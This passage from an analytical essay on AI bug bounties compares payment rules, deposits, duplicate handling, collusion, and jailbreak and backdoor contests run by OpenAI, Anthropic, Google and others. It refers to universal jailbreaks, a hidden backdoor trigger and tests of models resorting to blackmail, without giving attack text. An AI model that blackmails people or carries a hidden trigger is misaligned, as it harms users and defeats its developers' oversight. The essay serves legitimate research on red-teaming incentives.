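GitHub kept its bounty but restricted who could use it. In *Raising the bar*, it welcomed AI-assisted findings if the reporter had reproduced them and supplied a working demonstration. This makes a worthless report harder to prepare, but a reader of Cohen's post who had seen a security competition flooded with reports cautioned that chatbots can also produce demonstrations, and that these are hard to check.

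GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) announced a reputation requirement for reports from 27 July. Reporters whose past accuracy, as measured by the platform HackerOne, falls below a threshold get up to four initial submissions. GitHub also cut its public rewards and created an invitation-only tier, where a critical vulnerability pays at least $30,000 instead of $10,000. To qualify, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low.

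A submission limit caps how much one account can earn from worthless reports. In the running example, four free attempts are worth $400 on average and have an 8% chance of winning at least one bounty. The limit therefore deters people only if getting another account costs more than $400. Lower public rewards help because they reduce the value of each attempt.

For people with a good record, reputation works like a deposit. A researcher in GitHub's top tier who lost that status would earn at least $20,000 less for the next critical finding. Newcomers have no record to lose, so platforms have to limit their submissions or charge them.

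A competition can also require a minimum share of valid reports. According to a comment on Cohen's post, the audit platform Sherlock pays only researchers who have at least two valid bugs and whose submissions are more than 20% valid. Somebody who sent nine worthless reports, each with a 2% chance of being accepted, would meet both conditions only 1.3% of the time and would earn about $134 on average, compared with $900 under the ordinary rule. But an auditor whose only finding was one catastrophic flaw would earn nothing, so this rule is a poor choice for a principal looking for the worst thing its model can do.

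No published figures seem to show how much any of these charges or limits reduced worthless reports, or how many good auditors they drove away.

### Auditors who can't afford the charge

The strongest case against charges is that they exclude people with little money or experience. Wang and colleagues note that Google paid 632 researchers in 68 countries in 2023, and $102 takes far more work to earn in some of those countries than in others. Deposits also tie up money while the principal decides. An auditor with ten findings under review would have about $1,020 locked up, or $12,500 if the false acceptance rate were 20%.

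Newcomers would probably lose their deposits more often too, because they write less persuasive reports. Suppose the principal accepts only 30% of a newcomer's real findings, compared with 60% of an experienced auditor's. A $1,250 deposit cuts the newcomer's expected pay by 58%, from $1,500 to $625, but the experienced auditor's by only 17%, from $3,000 to $2,500. With a $102 deposit, the newcomer would lose only about $71 on average, so the objection is much weaker when the principal's test is accurate.

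Cohen proposes returning the deposit for any earnest submission, even a mistaken one. Suppose reviewers return it for 90% of the real findings they wrongly reject and for 10% of the worthless submissions. The minimum deposit rises from $102 to about $113, but its average cost to an honest auditor falls from $41 to less than $5. Auditors still need the money up front, and reviewers have to judge each sender's sincerity as well as the finding. Cohen expects arguments about this and suggests making refunds entirely discretionary if necessary, which would leave auditors relying on the principal's goodwill.

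Waivers help people without money, provided the right people get them. HackenProof lets researchers in its top 100 ask for credit when they have an urgent report, but they are the least likely to need it. A commenter on Stenberg's post suggested that established researchers could vouch for newcomers with genuine findings. This would work best if bad recommendations damaged the established researchers' reputations.

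A free first submission is simpler, but each one is worth $100 on average to somebody sending worthless reports. The principal would have to make a second account cost more than that, for example by checking identity documents, and some auditors would object to losing their anonymity. The principal could also accept free reports from anyone who waives the bounty. People who notice a flaw by chance could then report it without risking their money, and worthless reports sent this way would earn nothing.

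## Duplicates, false identities and copied findings

When several auditors report the same flaw, the principal has to decide which of them to pay. If every report earns something, an auditor can open a second account and report the flaw twice. A deposit doesn't prevent this, because the principal returns it when the reported flaw is real.

### Four ways to pay for one flaw

The principal can pay only the first auditor who reports the flaw, or pay one finder chosen at random. It can also divide the bounty equally among the finders, or reduce the total for each duplicate before dividing it. The next table shows an auditor's average pay from a $5,000 bounty under each rule if the auditor and a rival are equally likely to report first and, under the last rule, each duplicate cuts the total by 15%.

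| Payment rule | Sole finder | Sole finder with two accounts | Finder with one rival | Finder with one rival and two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reporter only | $5,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Random finder | $5,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $3,333 |
| Equal shares | $5,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $3,333 |
| Shrinking shares | $5,000 | $4,250 | $2,125 | $2,408 |

With equal shares, a second account raises an auditor's share from a half to two-thirds, and the honest rival's pay falls from $2,500 to $1,667. A random draw has the same effect on average, because the second account gives the auditor a second entry. With shrinking shares, a sole finder loses money by reporting twice, but a finder with a rival does not. Only paying the first reporter makes a second account useless both with and without a rival.

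Paying the first reporter also gets flaws reported quickly. If there is a 10% chance each week that a rival reports the flaw, an auditor who waits two weeks to report it loses $950 on average. But someone who spends an extra day improving the evidence may lose the whole bounty, so the rule encourages hasty reports. Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues (2021), in *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security*, list repeated work and lower report quality among the drawbacks of competing to report first. They put duplicates at 30–40% of bug bounty submissions, and note that researchers may spend weeks on the same bug when only the first to report it will be paid. Researchers have responded by rushing to new programmes and looking for easier bugs.

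Under the other three rules, the order of reports does not matter. Auditors can take the time to write a good report, but they can also withhold findings until the deadline. Cantina, a competition platform, encourages early submissions but does not score them higher.

A random draw and equal shares pay the same on average, but equal shares suit cautious auditors better. Shrinking shares lower everyone's expected pay, which might discourage auditors from searching. The effect is small when there are few auditors. In the earlier example of two auditors and a $10,000 bounty, each auditor in Gersbach and colleagues' model searches if their cost is below $4,444, and the chance that somebody finds the flaw is 39.5%. If two finders shared $8,500 instead of $10,000, the threshold would fall to about $4,370 and the chance of discovery to 38.9%.

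### Code4rena's formula

The best-known shrinking rule comes from Code4rena, the platform for auditing smart contracts. Code4rena's *Awarding* gives each of the n auditors who report the same high-risk flaw

10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ / n points

A medium-risk flaw is worth 3 points instead of 10. The platform divides the pot in proportion to each participant's points. The formula's constant used to be 0.9, and *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* (Drastic Watermelon, 2025) showed that participants could exploit the formula with false accounts at either value.

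| Situation | Points with 0.9 | Points with 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Sole finder, one account | 10 | 10 |
| Sole finder, two accounts | 9 | 8.5 |
| One rival, one account | 4.5 | 4.25 |
| One rival, two accounts | 5.4 | 4.82 |

A second account therefore pays only if the auditor is fairly sure that somebody else has found the flaw. If there is at most one rival, the auditor must put the chance of a rival above 53% with the old constant and above 73% with the new, lower one, so cheating is now riskier but can still pay.

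The second account harms honest finders more than it helps the cheater. With the new constant, it cuts the single rival's points from 4.25 to 2.41. It also reduces the total number of points, so the cheater's pay rises by a larger percentage than their points. For example, if a third auditor has a high-risk finding of their own and the pot is $20,000, the second account raises the cheater's points by 13% but their pay by 22%, from $4,595 to $5,593.

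To limit the loss of report quality, Code4rena adds 30% to the points of the submission the judge selects for the published report. It may also give partial credit, such as half, to a duplicate that misses the flaw's full severity. A partial duplicate still counts as a whole submission when the formula reduces the flaw's total points. In the platform's example, 19 auditors report one high-risk flaw and one auditor reports another. The sole finder earns $4,799, and the other 19 share about $201.

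That result is harsh for the 19 auditors, but it makes some sense, because a principal needs little help to learn of a flaw that 19 people notice. However, many attackers can probably find such a flaw too. An auditor who expects many others to find it has little reason to report it, and if everyone reasons this way, the principal may not hear about it.

Small changes to such formulas can make it profitable to submit the same finding from two accounts. Cantina's documentation divides a finding's points by 1 + 0.8 × (n − 1), where n is the number of finders. For a 10-point finding, this gives two finders 5.6 points each, but the documentation's examples give them 4.5, as under Code4rena's old rule. Under the printed formula, a sole finder who used two accounts would earn 11.1 points instead of 10.

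Nethermind's *Reward Distribution* describes a competition between AI agents in which a high-severity finding starts with a weight of 16 and loses 1 for each duplicate, down to a minimum of 4. An operator with one rival for a finding gains by reporting it again from a second account, whether each report receives the full weight or all the reports share it. Operators can also run ten copies of the same agent. Each copy finds the flaw independently, so a judge looking for copied text might find nothing wrong.

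### Halving the payment for every duplicate

To make a second account useless, the payment per report must fall faster. Suppose each of n reports earns f(n). An auditor who has submitted one of them can add another and collect 2 × f(n + 1). For this never to be profitable, f(n + 1) can't be more than half of f(n). The most generous rule that treats all reports alike therefore pays each finder

c / 2ⁿ⁻¹

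where c is the payment to a sole finder. Two accounts then earn exactly what one does, and three earn less.

*Argus* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) discusses this rule for a system that pays people to report pirated films and software. The rule's weakness is that it also reduces payments to honest people who find the same thing independently. With c at $5,000, two finders get $2,500 each, but five get about $313 each and ten get less than $10 each. Auditors also don't know what they have earned until the competition ends.

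If the total payout falls as more people report the same flaw, an attacker willing to give up their own reward can shrink everyone else's. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes this attack on TrueBit, a system that pays a jackpot to people who catch errors in outsourced computations. TrueBit deliberately plants some errors, much as a principal might plant flaws. When k people report an error, it limits the total payout to J / 2ᵏ⁻¹, where J is the jackpot for a single report. An attacker could wait for a planted error and report it under a hundred false identities, leaving other checkers with almost nothing. They would stop checking, and the attacker could then slip a false result past them. The paper proposes that checkers choose tasks at random, so that the attacker can't predict which results they will examine.

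The halving rule also stops working if the principal turns the payments into points and divides a fixed pot. In the $20,000 example, the two auditors who share a finding would get 5 points each and the third auditor 10. If one of the two submits the finding again from a second account, the cheater still has 5 points in total but the rival drops to 2.5, so the cheater's pay rises from $5,000 to $5,714. A principal who wants protection from false accounts has to fix payments in dollars and keep the money saved when findings are duplicated.

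### Paying earlier reports more

The halving rule pays so little because it treats the first report and the tenth alike. Zhang and colleagues propose four properties for a better rule:

- extra accounts never raise an auditor's total pay;
- earlier reports earn more than later ones;
- the principal can pay part of the reward straight away;
- every valid report is guaranteed some minimum amount.

The halving rule has only the first property. A simple rule with the other three initially promises the first reporter $5,000, the second $1,000, the third $200, and so on, with each amount a fifth of the one before. When a new report arrives, the principal deducts the newcomer's payment from the pay of *every* earlier reporter. After three reports, the auditors have $3,800, $800 and $200.

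The first reporter keeps at least $3,750 and the second at least $750, no matter how many reports follow, so the principal can pay those sums immediately.

An auditor gains nothing by using a second account to report the same finding after everyone else, because that account's payment is deducted from the auditor's own earlier payment. But the auditor gains if the second account reports before a rival. A first reporter followed by one rival earns $4,000. If the first reporter also sends the second report, the rival comes third, and the two accounts earn $3,800 and $800, or $4,600 in total. Changing the amounts can't remove this weakness while every report is guaranteed a minimum. Once many rivals have reported, one more report hardly lowers the first account's payment, but a second account that reported early still collects its minimum.

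| Independent finders | Total under Code4rena's formula | Total under the halving rule | Total when earlier reports earn more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | $4,250 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 3 | $3,613 | $3,750 | $4,800 |
| 5 | $2,610 | $1,563 | $4,696 |
| 10 | $1,158 | $98 | $4,688 |

The last rule pays most of the money to auditors, but it brings back much of the race to be first and gives the tenth finder almost nothing. It seems most useful where the principal can check identities and wants early reports, but also wants to pay the second finder.

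### Paying for each step of progress

A principal can avoid counting finders altogether if it can measure how much each submission improves something. Jacob Abernethy and Rafael Frongillo proposed a rule of this kind for machine-learning contests in 2011, and Zanolini and Le develop it for contests in which everybody improves the same piece of code. The principal publishes a price curve, Φ, before the start. Φ(x) is the dollar value the principal places on a score of x. A submission that raises the best score from a to b earns

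Φ(b) − Φ(a)

Suppose the price is $100 per point. Carol raises the score from 0 to 4 and earns $400. Alice then raises it to 14 in two steps of 5 points and earns $1,000. Zanolini and Le use this example to compare the per-step rule with four others:

- a single $1,000 prize for the last person to improve the score;
- prizes of $600 and $400 for the two largest total gains;
- $600 shared equally by everyone who gains at least 3 points;
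- $100 per point plus a $50 bonus for each accepted step.

| Payment rule | Somebody copies Alice's code and adds 0.01 points | Alice submits her two steps under two names | Alice cuts one step in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prize | Alice loses $1,000 | No change | No change |
| Two prizes | No change | Alice gains $400 | No change |
| Equal shares above a threshold | No change | Alice gains $100 | No change |
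| Bonus per step | No change | No change | Alice gains $50 |
| Per-step rule | No change | No change | No change |

When scores are exact, an auditor gains nothing by splitting a step from a to b at an intermediate score m. The two payments, Φ(m) − Φ(a) and Φ(b) − Φ(m), add up to Φ(b) − Φ(a), the payment for a single step. Merging two steps gains nothing for the same reason. Extra accounts gain nothing because names don't appear in the formula. The copier who adds 0.01 points earns $1, and Alice keeps what she earned.

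Zanolini and Le also prove that, among rules that depend only on a step's starting and ending scores, these are the only ones that resist every split and merge. A rule that paid the square of the gain, for example, would pay $100 for one 10-point step but only $10 for ten 1-point steps, so contestants would hold back small improvements and submit them together.

The principal's total payment equals the value of the final score minus the value of the starting score. It is guaranteed to stay within a budget B if and only if the highest value on the curve is at most B above the starting value. A fixed price per point can exceed any budget if scores can rise without limit, so the principal has to set a target score or flatten the curve at some point. These results assume exact scores. When scores are noisy, the principal needs the submission fee described in the previous section and may still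 overspend.

The payment formula affects how a bounty budget is split between early and later improvements. Zanolini and Le applied two formulas to the record of a public challenge to train a small language model as fast as possible. Paying a fixed price per second saved would have given the first 10 of 91 improvements 85% of the budget, while paying equally for equal percentage savings would have given them 43%.

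### The same work under two names

Zanolini and Le also recalculated the payments in a real contest to speed up code that protects Bitcoin from quantum computers. The published prizes totaled $20,000, with awards for the top three in each of two periods and $6,000 to be shared by everyone who improved the best score by at least 3%. The contest had two tracks, and they had records for one, in which 27 solvers made 44 accepted steps.

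On that track, the leading solver in the second period would have earned the first prize of $6,000. Submitting the same steps under two names would have won that solver the first and second prizes, worth $9,600 in total. The best manipulation found combined three names with the shared $6,000 and was worth $4,167. Two solvers could also have gained $3,286 by pooling their steps under one name. Under the per-step rule, none of these manipulations would have gained the solvers anything.

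Nobody is accused of doing this. The calculation treats the recorded scores as exact and shows only what the schedule would have paid. The same solver came second in the published ranking, which combined the two tracks.

### How well the per-step rule fits an audit

The rule requires a score that every submission can raise. The bias bounty of Globus-Harris and colleagues has such a score, because each accepted submission repairs part of a model and lowers its overall loss. Paying in proportion to the loss removed is a per-step rule with a linear price curve.

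Most audit findings are separate flaws. A model that reveals private data and gives dangerous chemistry advice has two problems, and neither report improves on the other. The principal could define the score as the total value of the distinct flaws it knows about. A new flaw would add its value to this total, and a duplicate would add nothing. The per-step rule, applied to that score at face value, pays the first reporter of each flaw. The proof that extra accounts and splitting gain nothing then still holds only if the judges never count one flaw as two.

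For jailbreaks, a principal could instead measure coverage. It might keep a secret set of 200 harmful requests and count how many the model answers under at least one accepted attack. Suppose the first attack succeeds on 60 requests, or 30%, and the second succeeds on 80, including 50 that the first already covered. The second attack adds 30 requests, or 15 percentage points. At $1,000 per percentage point, the first auditor would earn $30,000 and the second $15,000, and a reworded copy of either attack would earn nothing. Total payments could never exceed $100,000.

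This is an inference from the theory, and no published competition seems to have tried it. It would count two unrelated weaknesses as one if they unlock the same requests, even though the developer has to fix both.

The per-step rule also pays nothing for helping others. Zanolini and Le imagine an improvement worth 1 point that makes three later improvements worth 4 points each instead of 1. Its author earns only $100, although nine of the later points depended on it. An auditor who discovers a new kind of failure and then sees others collect bounties for its variants is in a similar position. Letting auditors name the earlier work they relied on doesn't solve this, because they can name a second account of their own. If honest and false credit look the same, a rule that neither rewards false credit nor punishes honest credit can't pay more for being named than it costs to give false credit.

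### Deciding which reports describe one flaw

All these rules depend on how the principal groups reports. If it treats ten prompts that exploit one weakness as ten flaws, an auditor can collect $50,000 instead of $5,000 without using a second account. If it groups reports too broadly, an auditor who finds something new gets only the share paid for a duplicate.

Code4rena treats reports as duplicates if they identify the same functional vulnerability, even if they describe different attacks or severities. This rule is workable when judges can read the faulty code. One report can also contain several flaws. Wang and colleagues note that reviewers at Google may split a single report into several bugs for different product teams.

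*SPECA* (2026) gives a harder case from an audit contest covering eleven programs that run the Ethereum network. After someone found that one program failed to apply certain limits, checking the others for the same mistake produced three more findings. The findings shared one idea, but each affected program's developers had a separate fault to fix. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models also raises the question of whether to count one finding or several. The answer probably depends on who is paying, since a single developer has one problem while a regulator running a competition across the industry may have several.

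One possible test for duplicates in a language model is to repair the first reported flaw, rerun the other attacks, and count those that stop working as duplicates. The result depends on how broad the repair is. A filter that refuses every question about chemistry would make many unrelated flaws look like duplicates, which would save the principal money. A patch that blocks only the exact wording of the first prompt would make every rewording look new. The principal should at least have to show auditors how it grouped the reports, so that they can dispute the grouping.

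The principal can also discourage auditors from splitting a finding by paying more for a report that covers a whole class of prompts. An auditor who finds such a class then has less to gain by submitting its prompts one at a time.

### Sealed submissions

An auditor who can see another's report can copy it. To prevent this, auditors can send a cryptographic hash of their report combined with a random secret, then reveal the report and the secret after the deadline. The hash proves that the report existed when the hash was sent, without revealing its contents. The secret stops others from checking guesses about the contents against the hash. *Argus* has a more elaborate version, in which informers prove that they have a pirated copy without revealing anything that would let others claim it too.

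Sealing reports until the end delays repairs. It also lets auditors claim priority for a finding and then keep quiet about it, so the principal may want to open reports of severe flaws immediately. Code4rena makes such an exception for "live criticals". Only submissions that meet its special rules for live criticals share the payment, which gives auditors a reason to report them promptly.

The number of duplicates should stay secret too. Some platforms judge submissions while the contest is still running and tell auditors when a finding is a duplicate. Drastic Watermelon points out that this removes the main risk of using false accounts. An auditor who learns that three people have reported the same high-risk flaw can add two more reports from false accounts and raise their own points from 2.7 to 3.9 under the old constant, or from 2.4 to 3.1 under the current one.

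Even knowing that someone has reported a problem may help a copier. In TrueBit, a visible challenge suggests that the result contains an error, so the design gives checkers a reason to issue fake challenges that hide the real ones. In an audit, announcing that someone has found a flaw in how the model handles medical questions would show other participants where to look.

### Collusion between auditors

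Checking identity documents makes false accounts harder to open, but an auditor can still give a finding to a friend who submits it under their own name. The formulas then produce the same payout as they would for a second account. With Code4rena's current constant, if one outsider has also found the flaw, two friends earn a combined 4.82 points by reporting it separately and 4.25 by submitting one report. If nobody else has found it, they earn 8.5 points with separate reports and 10 with one.

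Some teams openly combine their reports. Kupia, a group that enters audit contests, merges its members' duplicate findings, submits them through one person and divides each reward equally among the members who found the flaw. The principal gets fewer reports to read, but it doesn't learn that several people found the flaw independently.

Cooperation before anyone finds a flaw is more clearly useful. Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 17 members of the five highest-ranked teams in a large student security competition. The teams divided work by speciality, which reduced repeated effort. The researchers didn't interview weaker teams, so they can't show that dividing the work is why these teams did well, but the finding supports Code4rena's decision to encourage teams. But teammates may also agree to share findings and submit each one as many times as the formula rewards.

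*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes making each participant prove that they did the computation themselves, using records that contain a secret. The closest equivalent in an audit would be a log of every query from each account. It could expose someone who submitted a working attack with no failed attempts before it, although a friend who was given the attack could rerun the search to make the log look convincing. If the principal pays only the first reporter, passing the finding to a friend earns the pair nothing extra.

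## What existing programmes pay and what they receive

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all pay outsiders who find flaws in their AI systems, but who can earn a payment and how much they get depend on the kind of flaw. OpenAI and Google let anyone report flaws that resemble ordinary software bugs, such as an AI agent that sends someone's emails to a stranger. Google pays nothing for jailbreaks, while OpenAI and Anthropic offer tens of thousands of dollars for them, but mostly only to people they have selected to take part.

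### OpenAI's three bounties

OpenAI opened its safety bounty to the public on 25 March 2026. It covers agents that take harmful actions, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around its account controls. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a report can earn up to $7,500 if it describes a severe, consistently reproducible flaw and includes clear steps for fixing it. OpenAI decides the amount at its discretion.

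OpenAI also emphasised fixes when it first explained why it didn't pay for problems with the models themselves. The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* quotes the company as saying these are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The safety bounty still excludes jailbreaks.

OpenAI pays for one kind of jailbreak through a separate programme for vetted applicants. In 2025, it offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to all ten of its questions on biological and chemical safety, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. The GPT-5.5 round in 2026 kept the $25,000 reward but cut the list to five questions, which made the task much easier. If an attack has an independent 80% chance of getting an answer to each question, it gets answers to all ten in 11% of attempts and to all five in 33%. In July, OpenAI (2026)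 doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme ongoing. A fixed list of questions defines success in advance, though it doesn't make a jailbreak any easier to fix.

The third programme covers conventional security holes and pays much more. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, on average, OpenAI more than quadrupled the midpoints of its reward ranges for all but the least severe flaws. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one $100,000. In one of OpenAI's examples, reported in Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, the reward for a way to take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577.

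With every bonus, the $100,000 reward rises to $171,925. A reproducible demonstration adds only 15%, so most of the increase must come from the new loyalty tiers and campaigns to test newly launched features. The loyalty tiers could deter worthless reports in the same way as GitHub's reputation requirement, if researchers can lose their tier for sending them.

OpenAI's staff may move a report between its safety and security programmes. This matters to the auditor because the ordinary maximum reward for a critical flaw is four times as high in the security programme. Google has dealt with the same problem by having one panel decide all rewards and promising the higher of the amounts its abuse and security tables allow, as SecurityWeek reports.

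In 2024, OpenAI promised credit to the first person to report a unique vulnerability, if the report led to a code or configuration change. Under that wording, someone who submits a duplicate gets no credit, and neither does the first person to report a real flaw that the company decides not to fix.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets harmful answers whatever the question. The target is a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic gives accepted applicants a list of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with the current filters, which lowers the cost of searching. It pays more when the model's answers are more detailed and accurate. The maximum was $15,000 in the 2024 round and $25,000 in the 2025 round.

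The 2025 and GPT-5.5 rounds of OpenAI's biological bounty promised the full reward only to the first person to succeed. Anthropic pays for each novel technique, so an auditor who comes second with a different one can still earn something. Anthropic has sole discretion over whether two techniques are different, as it does over all other decisions in its programme.

Participants also sign a non-disclosure agreement that bars them from publishing a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Secrecy makes sense for attacks that extract information about biological weapons, but it also prevents an auditor whose finding Anthropic rejects from showing it to other experts to challenge the decision. Auditors' main protection against unfair rejection is probably that Anthropic wants good auditors to keep applying.

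In July 2026, Anthropic added a bounty for jailbreaks that unlock its models' hacking abilities. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026) describes the company's criteria for grading these jailbreaks, which include how widely known the technique is, how easily somebody could turn it into an automated tool, and whether it works for one prompt, one type of prompt or everything the user asks afterwards.

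Google sorts its AI products into tiers. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data through a flagship product, and $15,000 for the same attacks through a standard one. Attacks that steal sensitive data earn as much as $15,000 in both tiers and $10,000 in the lowest tier. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists Search, Gemini and Workspace among the flagships, and reports that bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a payment to $30,000.

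Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which used to cover AI products, explain why the company handles abuse separately from security. A security hole needs a fix, but Google often wants to keep a feature that people can abuse, so the feature needs protection against large-scale misuse. OpenAI makes a similar argument about jailbreaks, and both companies find it easiest to pay for flaws that an engineer can fix.

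### What HackerOne recommends

HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty* suggests these minimum rewards for security flaws in AI systems:

| Severity | System with some safeguards | System that is complex or already well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| High | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Medium | $750 | $2,000 |
| Low | $200 | $500 |

HackerOne runs bounty programmes as a business, so it has some interest in generous rewards. Still, OpenAI's products have presumably had a lot of testing, so its $7,500 limit for safety flaws looks low beside the minimums in the second column. OpenAI's security rewards and Google's AI rewards are well above those minimums.

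HackerOne recommends a different rule for safety, so the comparison isn't exact. The organiser defines "flags", which are particular bad outcomes, and pays a fixed sum for each according to its severity. An image containing blood, for example, might earn $250. HackerOne recommends this because many different prompts can trigger the same outcome. Flags make payments easy to predict, but the guide doesn't specify how often the organiser should pay for the same one. Paying every time would let auditors collect repeatedly for reworded prompts, while paying only once would mean that a second weakness leading to the same outcome earns nothing.

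HackerOne also advises organisers to postpone non-critical updates while auditors are working, which makes it easier to reproduce what they report.

### Checking a critique of the company programmes

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, argues that all three companies' programmes are too narrow. It claims that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six flaws since July 2025, with an average payment of $250 over the latest three months.

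OpenAI's announcement gives neither number. It also describes the public programme as new in March 2026, so the July 2025 date is right only if a private version came first. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reports that a few days after the launch, the programme's page on Bugcrowd, which hosts it, showed two rewards averaging $500, so a total of six some months later is plausible.

The $250 average is harder to reconcile with Quinn's figure. The critique gives $250 as the minimum payment, so an average of $250 means every reward in those three months was the minimum. The two rewards Quinn saw must therefore have been paid before that period. If the other four were all $250, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in total, compared with the $7,400 the DEF CON panel paid in two days.

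Average payouts can be low in security programmes as well as safety ones. Quinn found that OpenAI's security programme, which had rewarded 417 flaws and offered up to $100,000, had paid an average of $590.95 over the previous three months. The advertised maximum is therefore a poor guide to what a typical finding earns.

According to the critique itself, the most likely reason for so few rewards is that the systems are robust, but it may also be that too few people know about the programme or that OpenAI interprets the rules narrowly to save money. The number of rewards doesn't show which explanation is right, though planted flaws could help by showing how thoroughly auditors had searched.

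Some of the critique's other claims need correcting:

- It says every safety report to OpenAI must describe a flaw that reproduces at least 50% of the time. The announcement attaches that figure only to prompt injection and the data theft it enables.
- It gives Google's maximum as $20,000, which leaves out bonuses.
- It describes OpenAI's biological bounty as a three-month programme worth $25,000, which was true until July 2026.

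The first correction weakens one of the paper's main arguments against the 50% rule, which is that a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon. OpenAI's 50% rule doesn't apply to those jailbreaks, which belong to the biological bounty. The argument works better against the rule for prompt injection, since an attacker can target many victims.

The critique is right that the biological programmes require an application and a non-disclosure agreement, and that outsiders can't see what companies have rejected or why. It recommends publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports with explanations. That would take little effort, save auditors from searching for flaws that don't qualify, and make unfair rejections easier to spot. It also proposes letting language models grade submissions so that programmes can admit more people. This is riskier, because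 the models of 2025 were poor at recognising invalid reports and open entry brings in more such reports.

### Contests with fixed prizes

Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, found only five programmes that pay people to find bias in AI systems. All were time-limited contests run by American organisations, and four were open to the public. Their prize pools ranged from $7,000, the amount Twitter awarded in 2021, to $24,000. OpenAI now offers about twice the largest pool for a single biological jailbreak.

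Kucenko and colleagues argue that organisers should lower the technical requirements so that people who can't code can take part. This is a problem for designs like the automatic bias bounty described earlier, which asks auditors to submit working software. People harmed by a biased model may be well placed to notice the bias but unable to build a better model.

Anthropic's jailbreak contest of February 2025 has unusually complete results. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had a week to pass eight levels by jailbreaking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each level had a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. The prizes were $10,000 for the first participant to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks and $20,000 for the first to do it with one universal jailbreak.

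Participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model, or almost 900 each on average. Four teams passed every level. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a nearly universal technique, and two used several separate jailbreaks.

The two advertised prizes totalled $30,000, but Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000. The extra money benefited the later teams and probably Anthropic's reputation. But it motivated entrants less than an advance promise would have, because an entrant who took the rules literally had no reason to continue once others had won both prizes. Entrants found several routes past the filters, and a principal that wants this result should promise beforehand to pay for more than one.

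Anthropic reports that 183 active participants in an earlier invited test spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, an average of at least 16 hours each, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Such estimates of effort are relatively rare, and they make a lack of findings easier to interpret.

### When an unbeaten score keeps winning

Trishool runs recurring contests in which the same submission can win more than once, a less common rule. In December 2025, entrants had six days to submit tests of whether three language models resort to blackmail without being asked. A judge model scored the results. Every two days, the entrant with the highest score won, and the same submission won again if nobody beat its score in the next round. In a tie, the earlier submission won.

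If each round paid $1,000 (an invented figure), someone who took the lead in the first round and kept it would earn $3,000 over the six days, while someone who took it in the last round would earn $1,000. The rule therefore encourages early entries. It also stops people from winning later rounds with worse work, which is Trishool's stated reason for the rule.

But a leader gains nothing by improving a winning score. The leader does best to keep any improvement secret until a rival catches up, so the principal learns about it late or never. Also, a rival who beats the leader by a tiny margin takes the whole reward for that round. The per-step rule from the previous section avoids both problems because it pays for each improvement according to its size.

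Carrying scores over can also keep a lucky submission in the lead. If twenty equally good submissions receive scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will on average be about 9 points too high. A later submission would then have to be about 9 points better to have an even chance of winning. Trishool says its scoring accounts for variation in the models' behaviour, which should reduce the problem. Rescoring the leader every round would reduce it further.

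### A bounty that doubled every day

In July 2026, *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* invited people to find a backdoor, a hidden instruction that makes a model misbehave when it reads a particular sentence. The organisers released seven small language models. One revealed its backdoor when given a published prompt, so that entrants could see how the mechanism worked. Five were decoys, and one contained the target backdoor. Entrants had to recover the exact sentence that triggered it.

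The checking rule was very good because anyone could test an answer by typing it into the model, so a wrong sentence had almost no chance of being accepted. Before the start, the organisers published a cryptographic commitment to the answer and promised to reveal the answer on 21 July. They said that every published scanner they tried had missed the backdoor, and that a couple had rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one.

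The bounty was more questionable because an auditor who already had the answer could double the reward by waiting a day, at the risk that a rival would claim it first. The reward doubled daily until it reached $51,200 on 20 July, which implies it was only $100 on 11 July.

If V is today's bounty and p is the chance that a rival claims it before tomorrow, waiting one day is worth (1 − p) × 2V on average, which is more than V whenever p is below 50%. The next table shows the choice facing someone who finds the answer on 16 July, assuming that only the first correct answer earns the bounty.

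| Chance each day that a rival claims the bounty | Payment for claiming on 16 July | Average payment for waiting until 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3,200 | $33,592 |
| 20% | $3,200 | $20,972 |
| 50% | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| 60% | $3,200 | $1,311 |

Auditors should therefore wait to claim unless they think a rival is very close. This changes if several people are known to have the answer. Suppose three auditors all plan to wait until 20 July, when each has a one-in-three chance of being first. Each expects about $17,067, but any of them could take $25,600 by claiming a day earlier. If all three move to 19 July, the same reasoning favours 18 July, and so on back to the day when all three first had the answer. With only two auditors, claiming a day earlier pays the same on average as waiting, so both might well wait.

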